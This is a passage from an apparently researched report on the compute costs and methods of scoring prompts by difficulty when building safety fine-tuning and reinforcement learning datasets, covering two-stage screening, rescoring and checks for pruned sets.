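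Scoring is much easier to justify in reinforcement learning, where each pass over a prompt requires new responses. With 16 responses per prompt, the number NVIDIA used, and the same three judges, generating, judging and training take 16 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 112 units of compute per prompt. Dropping the 2,607 solved prompts in Gupta and colleagues' pool would save about 292,000 units per pass. The savings would exceed the compute used for scoring during the fifth pass if scoring used 64 responses per prompt, and during the first pass if it used eight (160,000 units), although using eight would misclassify more prompts. This may be why the developers' accounts describe difficulty filters mainly for reinforcement learning.

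In supervised fine-tuning, scoring makes the most sense when many training runs will use the scores, or when reference responses are expensive. If experts write or check every response, leaving out half the prompts could save far more than the scoring costs. For a single short run, a random subset is cheaper, and the developer could spend the savings on a larger subset or on repeating the run.

### Screening in two stages

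When the first two of three judges agree, the third can't change the majority, so it needs to run only when they disagree. If the first two agree on 90% of responses, this reduces the total from 960,000 judgements to 672,000.

A two-stage screen also reduces the number of responses the developer has to sample. The developer first samples, for example, eight responses to every prompt, then drops the prompts with no failures and selects those with at least four. Prompts with one to three failures are still uncertain, so the developer samples another 56 responses to each.

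The table shows estimates of how this would work with the failure rates Gupta and colleagues measured for the 8B model. The estimates use the middle of each range in their results as the true failure rate, so every prompt between 10% and 20% counts as 15%. They also assume the judges make no errors. In each row, a prompt skips the second stage if at least half of its first responses are failures, and the uncertain prompts get 64 responses in total.

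| First-stage responses per prompt | Total responses | Share of 320,000 | Prompts with failure rates of 10% or more that survive the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51,000 | 16% | 76% |
| 8 | 94,000 | 29% | 90% |
| 16 | 144,000 | 45% | 98% |

Screening with eight responses per prompt looks like a reasonable compromise. Most of the hard prompts it misses have failure rates between 10% and 20%. It also misses more than half of the prompts with rates between 5% and 10%, so it suits a developer who plans to train only on the hardest prompts. The developer can check whether the screen misses too much by sampling the other 56 responses for each of 100 dropped prompts. By this estimate, about three of the 100 should have a failure rate of at least 10%.

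Two-stage screening reduces the compute needed for scoring, but it would still take about 33 passes of supervised fine-tuning to save as much compute as the scoring uses. For a single run, training on a random subset takes less compute.

### When to score again

Later training can make old scores misleading. In Ai2's report, the 32B reasoning model's safety score rose from 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 68.8 after reinforcement learning, and to 83.6 after a longer run on the same data, which had no safety category. The score of a 32B model without written reasoning fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during preference training. A list of solved prompts made after supervised fine-tuning would have been out of date for both models.

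Scoring examples once, before training, takes the least compute. Ai2 did this for its 7B reasoning model and, to save compute, reused the filtered data as the starting point for the 32B model. It also tested whether scores transfer between two versions of the 7B model, one with preference training and one without. In reinforcement learning, the version without preference training did about as well on prompts filtered by the other version's scores as on prompts filtered by its own. Ai2 concludes that it would have learned little from the extra prompts the other version solved. The two versions are closely related, and the data wasn't about safety. In Tomar and colleagues' experiment on safety data, prompts that an 8B model had failed on were much less useful for two other models.

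Developers can also rescore prompts between rounds of training. NVIDIA rescored Nano's tasks whenever progress levelled off, using the best version of the model so far. In safety training, the second scoring should include the prompts that the developer dropped after the first. Scoring only the remaining prompts would show which of them the model has learned, but not which solved prompts it has forgotten. Sampling one response to each of the 2,607 solved prompts would take less than 1% as many responses as the original scoring.

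Scoring during training keeps the results current. In reinforcement learning this adds little computation, because training already generates and grades responses. DAPO's dynamic sampling works this way, and Ai2 uses a version that requests new prompts only as needed to fill a batch. Supervised fine-tuning generates no responses, so the developer would have to pause training and generate new ones each time. It would take less compute to test a few hundred held-out solved prompts regularly and rescore the whole pool only if the failure rate on them rises.

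### Effects on later rounds of training

Selection in one round also affects how well the model learns in the next. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) compared seven selection rules over five rounds of training on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. Each rule selected 25% of the data for a model with about 8 billion parameters. The table covers five of the rules. Its third column shows how quickly the model learned at the start of the next round.

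| Selection | Score in current round | Early learning in next round | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 |
| Largest gradients | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| Long-horizon | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 |

Selecting by loss or gradient size gave better scores than random selection in the current round, but almost doubled forgetting and slowed later learning. Yang and colleagues propose a long-horizon rule that starts from a score combining usefulness with diversity. It adds credit for covering neglected skills and for resembling a small sample of likely future tasks, and subtracts a penalty for repeatedly choosing similar examples. The rule scored one point lower than gradient selection in the current round.

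Yang and colleagues attribute this harm to the direction of the updates. Zeng and colleagues gave the same explanation for changes in refusals. The harm was greatest when consecutive tasks had little in common, such as mathematics followed by code or safety.

These figures should be treated with caution. The paper refers to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics" (LoRA trains a small set of added parameters) and lists "candidate datasets", so it is unclear to what extent the results come from full training runs. The reported values of the "myopia gap" also don't match its definition, which is the difference between a rule's short-term and long-term ranks, divided by six. Gradient selection ranks first in the short term and last in the long term, which should give a gap of 1, but the paper reports 0.47. Selection by quality ranks fifth on both, which should give 0, but the paper reports 0.36.

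The main results also don't include a separate safety score, and the model doesn't necessarily answer a high-loss prompt harmfully. The study is therefore weak evidence against failure-rate scoring. But it sensibly recommends that developers report forgetting, the speed of later learning, and results on the model's worst task and on unfamiliar data, as well as current performance and cost.

### Checks for a pruned set

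A developer can test a pruned safety set with five checks:

- Train on a random subset of the same size, drawn from the whole pool with solved prompts included. The reference responses should come from the same source as those in the pruned set. Repeat this with several random subsets, because one draw could be unusually good or bad.
- Give every model the same number of updates. Also train one on the full pool for that many updates, to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of shorter training.
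- Test solved prompts that were in neither training set, to check for forgetting.
- Measure over-refusal. If it differs between the models, adjust the share of harmless examples until it matches before comparing safety.
- Remove duplicates between the training and test sets, including reworded versions.

The test sets also need to be large enough to detect differences between models. Gupta and colleagues' mixed arms, for example, had attack success rates of 5.1% and 7.9%. With independent samples, each model would need about 620 test prompts for that difference to be twice its standard error.

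Ai2 removes overlap with test sets by looking for shared sequences of eight words or other tokens and dropping any training example that contains at least half of the sequences in a test question. This catches copied text but can miss text with a small change. For example, a 17-word question has ten eight-word sequences, and replacing the ninth word changes eight of them. Only 20% still match, so the reworded question stays in the training data.

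When Ai2 compared otherwise matched runs at an earlier stage of training, removing test questions that had leaked into the training data lowered some benchmark scores, left others unchanged and improved one. In safety data, two jailbreaks may disguise the same harmful request in entirely different words, so it is safer to group prompts by the original request and assign each whole group to either the training set or the test set.
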